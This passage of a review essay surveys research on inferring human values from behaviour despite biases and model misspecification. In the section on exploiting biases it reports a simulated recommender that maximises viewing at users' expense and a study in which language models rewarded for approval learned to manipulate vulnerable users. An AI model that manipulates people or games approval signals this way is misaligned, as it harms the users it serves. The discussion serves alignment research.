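Hong and colleagues also collected landing attempts from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers knew the true reward because the players' goal was to reach the landing pad. They trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human planner. The learner's model was a mixture of this program and a near-optimal player, and the learner located the pad more accurately as the imitation program's share of the mixture grew. This is useful evidence,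 but the test was easy in two ways. The learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and its model was improved by mixing in the correct planner, which a psychologist revising a theory doesn't have.

### Errors that a learner can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) sets out to describe every mismatch between the model and the person that leaves the inferred rewards equivalent to the true ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends this to inferred rewards that are only approximately right. It uses a measure of distance between two reward functions that is 0 if both rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites.

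They prove that a noisy-rational learner gets a person's rewards nearly right only if she behaves exactly like a noisily rational person with slightly different rewards. If she is noisily rational except that a blue packet adds a tenth of a unit to an option's appeal, the learner will infer that she slightly likes blue, which does little harm. The smoker's craving also works like a change in rewards, but a larger one. It adds two units to the appeal of buying, which outweighs her one-unit preference for not buying.

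Getting the noise level β wrong is harmless if β is the same in every choice. A learner that assumes β is 1 when it is really 2 will infer that all of a person's preferences are twice as strong as they are, but it will still rank every policy correctly. If β is instead 3 when she is rested and 1 when she is tired, the same learner will infer that the preferences she shows when rested are three times as strong as they are, while judging those she shows when tired correctly.

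Other errors are more serious. For any planner in which choice probabilities change smoothly with the rewards, including the noisy-rational one, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. Suppose one person values two meals at 100 and 99.99, and another values them at 99.99 and 100. If β is 1, the first person chooses the first meal 50.25 per cent of the time and the second person chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. Almost any error in the model could make the learner confuse the two people, although their preferences are opposite. The harm in this example is smaller than the theorem suggests, because either person would lose only a hundredth of a unit by getting the wrong meal. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the overall strength of preferences, so it treats a person who hardly cares the same as one who cares a lot.

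The result about discount factors is harder to dismiss. Suppose a woman's true discount factor is 0.90 per day, and she chooses a salad over a burger 73 per cent of the time, so the salad is worth one unit more to her. The learner assumes a factor of 0.91. One reward function that fits her choices perfectly assigns 1 to the salad, and assigns the burger 910 today and −1,000 tomorrow. With the learner's factor, the burger is worth 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. With her true factor, it is worth 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10. An assistant that accepted these rewards and later corrected its discount factor would serve her the burger.

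A more accurate discount factor doesn't remove the problem, because a larger gain today and loss tomorrow can offset the smaller error. If the learner assumed 0.9001, a burger worth 90,010 today and −100,000 tomorrow would fit equally well and again be worth 10 at her real discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that however close the assumed factor is to the true one, the learner isn't guaranteed to get within a distance of 0.5.

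The same is true of errors about the consequences of actions. A bet that wins 99 units 1 time in 100 and otherwise loses 1 unit is worth nothing on average, so adding it to an option doesn't change anyone's behaviour in these models. If the chance of winning is really 2 in 100, the bet is worth 1 unit on average, and a bigger bet would be worth more.

Rewards of 100,000 units for lunch are implausible. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these results, but point out that the designers must be sure not to exclude the true one. Real preferences do sometimes involve a gain now and a loss later. An evening of heavy drinking brings pleasure that night and a hangover the next day, and a learner that ruled out this pattern would get the drinker's preferences wrong.

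A hyperbolic discounter doesn't have a single discount factor. With the impatience used in the earlier example, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, but the sixth reduces what remains by only a seventh. A learner that assumes a constant factor of 0.7 will treat a gain of 70 followed a day later by a loss of 100 as neutral. The discounter values the same deal at 70 − 50 = 20 if it starts today, and at about −2.6 if it starts in five days. Skalse and Abate leave open whether an equivalent of their theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting. It would be surprising if such a theorem allowed more error, since the learner's discount factor is wrong by a different amount at each delay.

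### Why the two analyses disagree

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring reward error by ordinary distance. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves the rewards very far from their original values without changing any preference, while two sets of tiny rewards can be close together and rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also object that the condition for the bound is hard to interpret, and that in most real cases more than one reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged these limitations.

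The two analyses also differ in how much the learner knows at the start. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, it knew everything about the reward function except one number, so it could misjudge how much the goal was worth but could not attribute other goals to the person. In Skalse and Abate's theorems, it may have to consider every possible reward function, and the guarantee must hold for whichever of the best-fitting ones it picks. A household assistant would be somewhere in between. It can safely assume a lot about what someone wants for lunch, but it has to learn values because nobody can list everything a person cares about.

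### Learning the planner from data

Since choosing a bias by hand is risky, a learner might try to infer how a person plans as well as the rewards she is pursuing. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that she can write it again.

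Their learner represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. Training adjusts the network's settings until its policies match the demonstrator's. The learner can then keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the policy on a new map matches the demonstrator's.

Because behaviour alone can't separate rewards from mistakes, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. The demonstrator must plan in the same way on all similar maps, which is already a strong requirement for a person. The learner must also either know the true rewards on some of the maps or assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the first case, the learner had 7,000 examples with known rewards and inferred the rewards for another 1,000. In the second, it knew no rewards, but its network started out imitating an optimal planner.

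Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 simulated demonstrators. Six were noise-free: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and two that misjudged probabilities. The other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table gives the average percentages.

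| Planner used for inference | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimality | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

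Learning the planner gave the best overall averages. But for demonstrators without noise, it was hardly better than assuming they were optimal, even though five of the six had a systematic bias. An exact calculation that ignored the biases did better still, so the network's imprecision lowered scores more than the biases did. The clearest benefit was for the noisy hyperbolic discounters. Assuming noise gave a score of about 76 per cent, and training on known rewards raised it to almost 99. The test was also fairly easy. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner could often score well just by finding the most valuable square, since the best plan was to go there and stay.

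The assumption of near-optimality was essential. When the network and the rewards were trained together from scratch, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet this learner was the best at predicting the demonstrators' behaviour on new maps. For the optimal demonstrator, it was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal.

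### Putting a limit on people's mistakes

Recent work tries to avoid describing the planner at all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the learner keeps those that no limit rules out.

For example, suppose a café and a doughnut shop share one unit of value, and the café's share is r. A man who always eats doughnuts loses at most 0.4 by doing so. The café's advantage, r − (1 − r), is therefore no more than 0.4, so r is at most 0.7. A second person always eats at the café and loses at most 0.1, so r is at least 0.45. Together, these bounds place r between 0.45 and 0.7, even if neither person is choosing well.

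Kim and colleagues give two guarantees that the remaining reward functions will be close to correct. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal. The other doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal, but it requires enough variety in their behaviour and nearly exact limits on how irrational each of them is. In effect, precise knowledge of each person's irrationality can replace the assumption that people are nearly rational.

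All of this depends on the limits being correct. If the café's true share is 0.8, the man loses 0.6 by eating doughnuts, and a declared limit of 0.4 excludes the true share. Someone who believed the smoker never sacrifices much by buying cigarettes would exclude the possibility that she badly wants to quit. A very generous limit avoids this error but excludes almost nothing. Even correct limits never exclude a reward function that values everything equally, so the method needs further rules to choose between the remaining candidates.

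*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) keeps a form of noisy rationality and lets the learner choose the environments in which it observes an expert. A robotics laboratory, for example, might vary the weight or friction of the objects that a human operator moves. With well-chosen environments, the learner needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. The main results assume that the expert plans optimally apart from a known level of noise. If the expert falls short of this, the guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

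This result is much less pessimistic than Skalse and Abate's. Villin and colleagues assume that the learner has a complete list of the features that matter to the expert and a limit on how much each can matter, which rules out arbitrarily large loans. They also judge the inferred rewards by how well a policy based on them performs, so errors that don't affect performance don't count. More demonstrations shrink the rest of the error but not the extra part. That part might be small for a skilled operator, but for a smoker who wants to quit and buys a packet every evening, it could be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

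### Several biases at once

Most of these experiments used simulated people with a single bias, sometimes with added noise, in worlds with a few dozen or a few hundred locations. Evans and colleagues' learner allowed for false beliefs and temptation together, but its walkers were also simulated, and its map was small. The road-crossing and driving experiments on limited foresight used real participants, whose true rewards nobody knew. Hong and colleagues avoided that difficulty by giving their ten players a goal, but that would not work for finding out what people want from their lives.

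Several biases can interact in ways that a test of one bias would miss. Suppose a woman can queue tonight for a ticket to tomorrow's concert, which is worth 10 to her. Half the people in the queue get a ticket, but she thinks her chance is 80 per cent. She is also impatient, so tonight the concert seems worth only half its real value. She will therefore queue if the effort is below 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4. The learner observes this limit of 4 and works backwards:

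| Biases in the learner's model | Inferred value of the concert |
|---|---|
| None | 4 / 0.5 = 8 |
| Overconfidence only | 4 / 0.8 = 5 |
| Impatience only | 4 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 16 |
| Both | 4 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 10 |

The model without biases is wrong by 2, because her overconfidence and impatience nearly cancel out. Adding either bias alone raises the error to 5 or 6, even though she has both. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' bound, which depends on how well the model predicts the person's behaviour under her true rewards. For a concert worth 10, the model without biases predicts that she will accept an effort of up to 5, which is close to the truth. The models with one bias predict 8 and 2.5. So a designer who adds well-established biases one at a time can't assume that each addition will improve the inferred values.

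### Does knowing people's biases make exploitation easier?

A detailed planner might also be dangerous in itself. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a system with its own goals that knows people's irrationalities can get what it wants from them without giving anything in return, whereas one that knows only their preferences has to offer them something they want. They conclude that a system should learn values directly, rather than first learning people's biases and then inferring their values from their behaviour.

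They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Write Δ_R for the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p for its distance from her weaknesses. The probability that she watches to the end, and the value to her of doing so, are

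$$P(\text{watch}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}, \qquad \text{value} = 10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$$

Suppose one video fits her preferences well but has few tricks, with Δ_R² = 0.04 and Δ_p² = 0.74. She has a 46 per cent chance of finishing it and gains 6 units if she does. For a second video, Δ_R² and Δ_p² are both 0.13. She has a 77 per cent chance of finishing it and loses 3 units if she does, because she could have been doing something better. A service that picks the video she is most likely to finish will choose the second.

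In the simulation, a service that had full information about its users and maximised viewing got them to finish 77 per cent of its videos and left them about 2.4 units worse off. When a service instead chose the video each user would like best, users finished 46 per cent and ended up about 3 units better off. Among the services that maximised viewing, the one that started with information only about users' preferences did the least harm. The one that started with information only about their irrationalities initially exploited these irrationalities as much as possible.

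The simulation supports a narrower conclusion than Gorman and Armstrong draw. Its formula for value leaves out the irrational features, which builds in the assumption that appealing to them does nothing for the user. The service that started out knowing only users' preferences also had just a temporary advantage, because it learned their weaknesses as it watched them, and its recommendations got worse for them. All the services that maximised viewing moved towards the same harmful result, whatever they knew at first. The service that chose videos for the users' benefit did not harm them, so the goal mattered more than the initial knowledge.

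The claim that a system must offer a fair trade if it knows only people's preferences is also too strong. Someone who knows what a parent cares about most can make a threat without knowing anything about the parent's biases. Withholding a description of human weaknesses from a system may also achieve little if the system learns from people's reactions. In Williams and Carroll's experiment, rewarding language models for approval was enough for them to learn to manipulate vulnerable simulated users.

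It is also unclear how a system could learn people's values from their behaviour without a model of their mistakes, and an assistant needs such a model to help them. But the information that lets an assistant steer the smoker away from the shop would also let a tobacco company send her an advertisement just as she arrives. The case for restricting these models is therefore strongest where someone with other goals could obtain them, or where developers are still correcting the assistant's goals.

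## Evidence beyond choices

A person's choices alone can't show which ones were mistakes, so a learner needs other evidence. It could measure how she decides, ask her what she wants, consult other people's judgements of her, or use a computer model trained on the behaviour of many people. Each source removes some ambiguity, but the learner still has to interpret the evidence.

### How long a choice takes

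Psychologists use the term "process data" for measurements of how someone reaches a decision, and response time is the easiest kind to collect. Suppose an online shop shows a customer one product at a time and she skips nearly all of them. The shop can't tell from her choices alone which products she almost bought. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this tendency to estimate the strength of each preference.

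The method assumes that evidence about the two options builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold in favour of one of them. Let u be the difference in value between the options and a the height of the threshold, which is higher for a more cautious person. Then

$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2au)}, \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

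The first formula is the noisy-rational one, with 2a in place of β. In the second, tanh levels off at 1 as au grows, so a strong preference leads to a quick decision.

Suppose a is 1 and the shop measures time in seconds. If buying a product is worth 3 units less to the customer than skipping it, she skips it 99.8 per cent of the time. If buying is worth 5 units less, she skips it 99.995 per cent of the time. If the shop shows her each product 100 times, she will most likely skip both every time. But she takes 0.33 seconds on average to skip the first and 0.20 to skip the second. According to the paper's formulas for large samples, a learner using only her choices would need at least 30 times as many observations to estimate the first value equally well.

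Decision times can also separate the strength of a preference from caution. A careful person (a = 1) who slightly prefers salad (u = 0.5) picks it 73 per cent of the time, and so does a hasty person (a = 0.5) whose preference is twice as strong. But the careful person takes 0.92 seconds on average and the hasty one 0.23. Decision times could therefore correct the errors of a learner that assumes a person's choices are equally noisy when she is rested and when she is tired, provided that tiredness works by lowering her threshold.

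In simulations based on three real datasets, a learner with a fixed amount of time was significantly less likely to misidentify a person's favourite option when it also used decision times. The improvement came from cases where preferences were strong, and decision times added little when they were weak.

*ResponseRank* (2025) acknowledges that response times do not always reflect preferences this neatly. A customer may be slow because someone has rung the doorbell. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a training method that stops small errors in the model of response times from biasing the inferred rewards. But no refinement of the timing model would help with the smoker, because her craving helps push her towards the threshold and the method would count it as part of u. If she buys her cigarettes without hesitating, a learner that measures her decision times will infer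 that she wants to smoke, and will do so after fewer evenings than a learner that sees only her choices.

### Eye movements and brain recordings

Eye movements can also help show whether a person considered an option at all. If a camera shows that a driver never looked towards the ice, the learner has no reason to infer that she likes driving on it. Looking towards the ice is weaker evidence that she noticed it, because a driver can look straight at ice and not take it in.

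The reward-related brain activity that Daw and colleagues recorded mixed stored values with values computed by planning, so it did not give direct access to what a person wants. A learner that used such activity to measure those wants would need to separate the two components and then decide which to trust, and the recording can help only with the first step.

### What people say

The obvious way to find out whether the smoker wants to quit is to ask her. Economists call her answer a stated preference and her purchases revealed preferences. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and social desirability, while revealed preferences emerge from behaviour under real-world constraints. Neither is always the better guide to what she wants, because a craving can distort her purchases and a wish for approval can distort her answer.

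How much a smoker's answer reveals about whether she wants to quit depends on who is asking. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that she does, and that smokers who want to quit would say so 90 per cent of the time, whoever asks. If 60 per cent of contented smokers would also tell a friend they want to quit, hearing it raises the assistant's confidence to only 60 per cent. If just 20 per cent of them would say it in an anonymous survey, the same answer there raises its confidence to 82 per cent. The assistant therefore needs a model of how people answer questions, just as it needs a planner to interpret purchases.

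People's explanations of their choices provide information that the choices alone don't. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) tested whether people's preferences between chatbot responses reflect their values. It used conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, a dataset in which users say which responses they prefer and give written feedback. A language model sorted the users' reasons into seven categories, including factual accuracy, fluency and agreement with their values.

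Users explicitly attributed their preference to values in only 11.4 per cent of the feedback. This share did not rise steadily as the values expressed in the responses diverged more. So even in conversations about values, a reward model fitted to these preferences would mostly learn what makes a response good in general. It might give higher scores to responses that fit the users' values less well.

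The figure probably understates how often values mattered. Someone may call a response more helpful because it supports her side of an argument, without realising that this is why she likes it. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they had never made, so a sincere explanation can still be wrong.

Even so, people's reasons could help a learner to generalise. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a utility function records what someone chooses but not why, so it can't represent one preference justifying another. The paper also points out that a system could ask about infinitely many comparisons and needs a theory of values to choose which ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that a system is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways she would endorse unless it understands how she derives them from her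 reasons and values.

### Inferring one value from another

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that many of our values derive from more basic ones, so a learner can infer values it has never observed from those it already knows. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because he assumes that the man cares about his health. Few people have ever had a chance to show this preference by their behaviour. Statistical methods can predict which songs a Spotify user will like, but they have no precedents for a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened.

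His proposal is that the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value, r(o), plus the value of the difference it makes to other outcomes:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{x}\big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big]\,\big[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\big]$$

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose flu is 50 units worse for her than no flu, and she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 10 per cent to 4. The protection is worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 units. If the injection has an intrinsic value of −1, vaccination is worth 2. If she learned she was already immune, vaccination would be worth −1 and she would stay at home. A standard IRL system might instead infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and book her an injection she doesn't need.

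The same reasoning works in reverse. If Miriam accepts the injection, the protection must be worth at least 1 unit to her, so she must consider flu at least 17 units worse than no flu. But we can infer this only if we know her beliefs. If she thought the vaccine lowered her risk by only 2 percentage points, the minimum would be 50 units. The same ambiguity arises with the woman who might love the café's food or just be confident that it is open.

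The formula also doesn't exclude any set of values, because some assignment of intrinsic values will make it hold whatever someone values and believes. For example, Miriam might value vaccination for its own sake, as a civic duty. The method makes predictions only if the learner also assumes something about intrinsic values, for instance that people value few things for their own sake.

De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience in which people compute expected values, which he considers overwhelming support for his view. But neither a price that began with a social security number nor a stored value for pressing a lever derives from anything more basic that the person wants. His method should therefore work best where people share basic goals and know the relevant facts, as with scorpions and floods. He leaves open what a system should do for someone who values smoking only because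 she wrongly believes it is harmless.

### Judging each other's mistakes

De Font-Reaulx can be confident about a stranger because he knows what people are generally like. Armstrong proposes using this kind of knowledge to distinguish preferences from mistakes. He imagines two agents who both offer more for a box of chocolates after hearing a high number, as the business students did with wine. The first is biased. The second makes no mistake, because it likes paying prices close to numbers it has heard recently. The two agents behave identically, so no observation of their behaviour could distinguish them, yet hardly anyone would accept the second as a description of a human being.

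Armstrong attributes this agreement to people using much the same mental machinery to judge themselves and each other. A drunk man's friends will say that drink makes him worse at carrying out his long-term plans, and when he is sober he will probably agree. Armstrong therefore proposes the normative assumption that one person's view of another's wants and rationality is evidence about what they really are. This assumption counts against the second chocolate buyer and against the account in which the smoker wants cigarettes but fails every morning to buy them.

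Armstrong gives three cases in which a single detail lowers what a buyer will pay for chocolates:

| What changes | Armstrong's prediction of how people will judge the effect |
|---|---|
| The buyer has just heard a low number | Nearly everyone calls it a bias |
| The seller is very rude | People disagree |
| The chocolates taste disgusting | Nearly everyone calls it a preference |

Armstrong thinks that if an AI system could classify cases like these as people do, it could begin to learn human preferences from behaviour. He adds that researchers already rely on such judgements, without saying so, when they choose scenarios and adjust their models until a simulated agent seems human. In doing so, they project their own view of rationality onto the agent.

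One objection is that people's judgements differ. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Judgements can also depend on how a question is worded. The smoker's purchase sounds like a lapse if the question is whether she "gave in", and like a choice if it is whether she "treated herself". A learner could treat disagreement as a reason to be unsure, as with the rude seller, but widespread agreement isn't always reliable either. For example, many teachers once regarded left-handed writing as a fault and made children switch.

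Evidence also suggests that people tend to overestimate each other's rationality. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model in which the chooser is noisily rational.

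People's own choices look much less rational. In a dataset of nearly 10,000 choices between gambles that Liu and colleagues examined, people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the option that had the higher average payoff. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, and a person who prefers a safe 5 dollars to a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff isn't necessarily making a mistake. But Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which people predicted that others would be closer to neutral about risk than those others were. If people tend to overlook each other's irrationality, a learner that relies on their judgements will overlook it too.

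The tendency isn't universal. Evans and colleagues' participants readily explained the walker's doughnut as a lapse if they knew about her earlier choices. Armstrong's assumption is therefore more promising when the people judging someone's behaviour know something about that person's history.

### A model trained on ten million choices

A model might learn the regularities of human choice directly from data, so that nobody would have to specify a planner. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

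Binz and colleagues reserved 10 per cent of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual response, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores mean that the models typically gave the actual response a probability of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent, respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

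It also did better in experiments that were not part of its training:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game with the magic-carpet story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Repeated choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

These results are impressive for a single model, though Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data come disproportionately from educated people in rich Western countries.

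Critics doubt that Centaur works the way a person does. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four of the experiments, or replaced them with a command to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four. When only the sequence of answers remained, it beat them in two. Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it made some use of the context. But much of its success probably comes from patterns in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat the previous one.

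Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person throughout a task. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a game in which one option pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. A rule that repeats the last choice correctly predicts a good player's choice on most rounds. When the rule plays the game itself, it tends to stay with the old option after the swap.

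When Centaur played, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In another task, people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in this task, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when it had more rounds left. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made many more errors than people.

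University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues ran further tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a human's. O'Grady (2025) reports that critics complain the model recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman speed.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition because it proposes no mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system produces them the way people do. An engineer who only wants predictions could ignore this objection, but a value learner needs to know which parts of the process are mistakes. Even a perfect Centaur would only approximate Christiano's lookup table, which doesn't identify the mistakes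 either.

A good predictor can still help researchers find a planner. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each product positively. Some experts were more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people counted positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this strategy fit the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur did.

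The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules improved the model's score from 181.7 to 71.7 on a measure where lower is better. The new model was about as good as Centaur, which scored 72.5, and simple enough for a person to understand.

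This is the most useful Centaur result for a value learner because it provides an explicit planner that researchers can examine. But the experimenters had set how reliable each expert was, so they could work out which choices were mistakes. The smoker's motives have no reliability scores, and a better description of how she weighs them would not supply any.

### Language models as interpreters of people

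Developers train language models on vast amounts of text in which people explain themselves and each other, so a general-purpose model may be able to interpret behaviour without learning from experiments. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked why someone made a choice. This is useful because two options can differ in thousands of ways, and a learner has to guess which few mattered. If the guess is in words, the person can also read it and object. However, an explanation can be reasonable and still be wrong.

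Liu and colleagues tested whether language models make the right assumptions about people by asking several models to predict choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option that had the higher average payoff, but only at about 0.61 with what people chose. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers became less rational and closer to the human data.

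The models also judged the 47 choices between sweets. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human participants' ranking, and at 0.87 when the items were electric shocks. So the model interpreted other people's choices much as people do. Like the participants, it also seems to treat people as fairly rational, which is unhelpful in a system meant to detect mistakes.

Liu and colleagues ran the test with sweets and shocks in spring 2024, and newer models may be better at interpreting people. More recent experiments examine the models' own choices, which are only indirect evidence of this ability. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that leading reasoning models come relatively close to rational maximising when they choose between gambles. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), however, describes consistent human-like biases in language models, such as overweighting small probabilities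 when they read a description of a gamble.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model read a sentence that presented a purchase as either a treat or a practical necessity, then chose between a standard and a premium version of the product. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was presented as a treat. People's choices shift in the same direction. The theory that Sun and colleagues were testing is that people care more about quality and less about price when they think of something as a treat.

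Sun and colleagues measured sensitivity to price and quality in ten of the models, and only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and sentence showed both of the changes the theory predicts. Another 62 per cent showed one of them, and 12 per cent went the wrong way on both. The study had no new human participants, so it compared the models with a theory and earlier experiments. Still, the results suggest that a model can reproduce a human bias for different reasons than people have. An assistant that assumed people worked as it did might correctly predict that a shopper will buy the expensive jam and still be wrong about how she would react to a higher price.

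*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model for only part of the inference. The model suggests goals an agent might have and how it would probably act given each goal, and the system then infers the agent's goal from its actions. The researchers compare its conclusions about an agent's favourite restaurant with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. This tests whether the system reasons correctly from a given planner, but it can't show that the planner describes people, because the exact calculation also assumes a planner.

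Suppose a language model reads about the smoker and calls her purchase a lapse. That is a sensible guess, and an assistant could reasonably act on it by suggesting another way home. But the model learned to call such purchases lapses from how people write about smoking, so its guess relies on Armstrong's normative assumption. Developers can use a survey to check whether the model's judgments about which choices are mistakes match most people's, but not whether most people are right about the smoker. They could ask her, but if she said she had simply felt like a cigarette, they would have to decide how much weight to give her answer.

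## Whose verdict counts when the parts disagree

A learner that has solved all the earlier problems and knows every part of the toy agent exactly still has to decide what would be good for the agent. In the example where the noisy-rational formula failed, the three orderings were W≻Z≻X≻Y, Z≻X≻Y≻W and X≻Y≻W≻Z, and Y was the same lunch as X, served cold. The verdicts in the table come from applying a few simple rules directly to these orderings, not from any published paper.

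| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Reject whatever all three orderings rank below some other option | Rejects Y, keeps W, X and Z |
| Give 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place | X with 6 points (Z has 5, W has 4, Y has 3) |
| Trust only W≻Z≻X≻Y | W |
| Trust only Z≻X≻Y≻W | Z |
| Trust only X≻Y≻W≻Z | X |

So the learner could serve anything except the cold lunch and have a reasonable rule to justify it.

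Points are a less fair compromise than they look, because X wins only if Y, the cold lunch, is on the menu. Without Y, each ordering gives 2, 1 and 0 points, and W, X and Z tie on 3. Adding Y gives each option one more point for every ordering that ranks it above Y, so X gains three points, Z two and W one. The result also depends on weighting the orderings equally. If W≻Z≻X≻Y counts double, W, X and Z tie on 7, and with any greater weight W wins.

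### Trusting only the model-based system

A post on the forum LessWrong tentatively suggested that people might, on reflection, accept the preferences of the model-based system, suitably extrapolated, as their real values. They might reject stored values and Pavlovian responses as crude shortcuts that evolved because they take little computation.

The woman who presses a lever for food she doesn't want is the best case for this view. If someone pointed out what she was doing, she would probably stop, and she would lose nothing by stopping. The stored value was only an estimate of how useful pressing would be, so it makes sense to ignore it once it is out of date.

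An early objection was that love and friendship might depend on the other two systems. A father who picks up his crying daughter before thinking about it is responding to a cue, and he would not want an assistant to treat the impulse as an error. Another reader pointed out that natural selection acted only on the combined output of the three systems, so none of them had to give sensible results alone. For example, a person's plans may leave out rest because tiredness has always stopped her anyway.

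The model-based system also doesn't supply all its own values. Planning can show that the lever leads to food, but hunger and past pleasure help determine what the food is worth. A learner that relied only on this system would still have to decide which of these influences were legitimate. According to the post, nobody knew whether the system uses anything like a consistent utility function.

### Preferences about preferences

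Another way to choose between the parts is to ask what the person thinks of them. Sotala cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Philosophers call the second desire a higher-order preference.

This approach is attractive because the person, rather than the designers, decides which of her motives are mistakes. A smoker's craving counts as a mistake if she would rather not want cigarettes, but not if she is content to want them. Most of the business students would presumably also disown the effect of their social security numbers on what they offered for wine.

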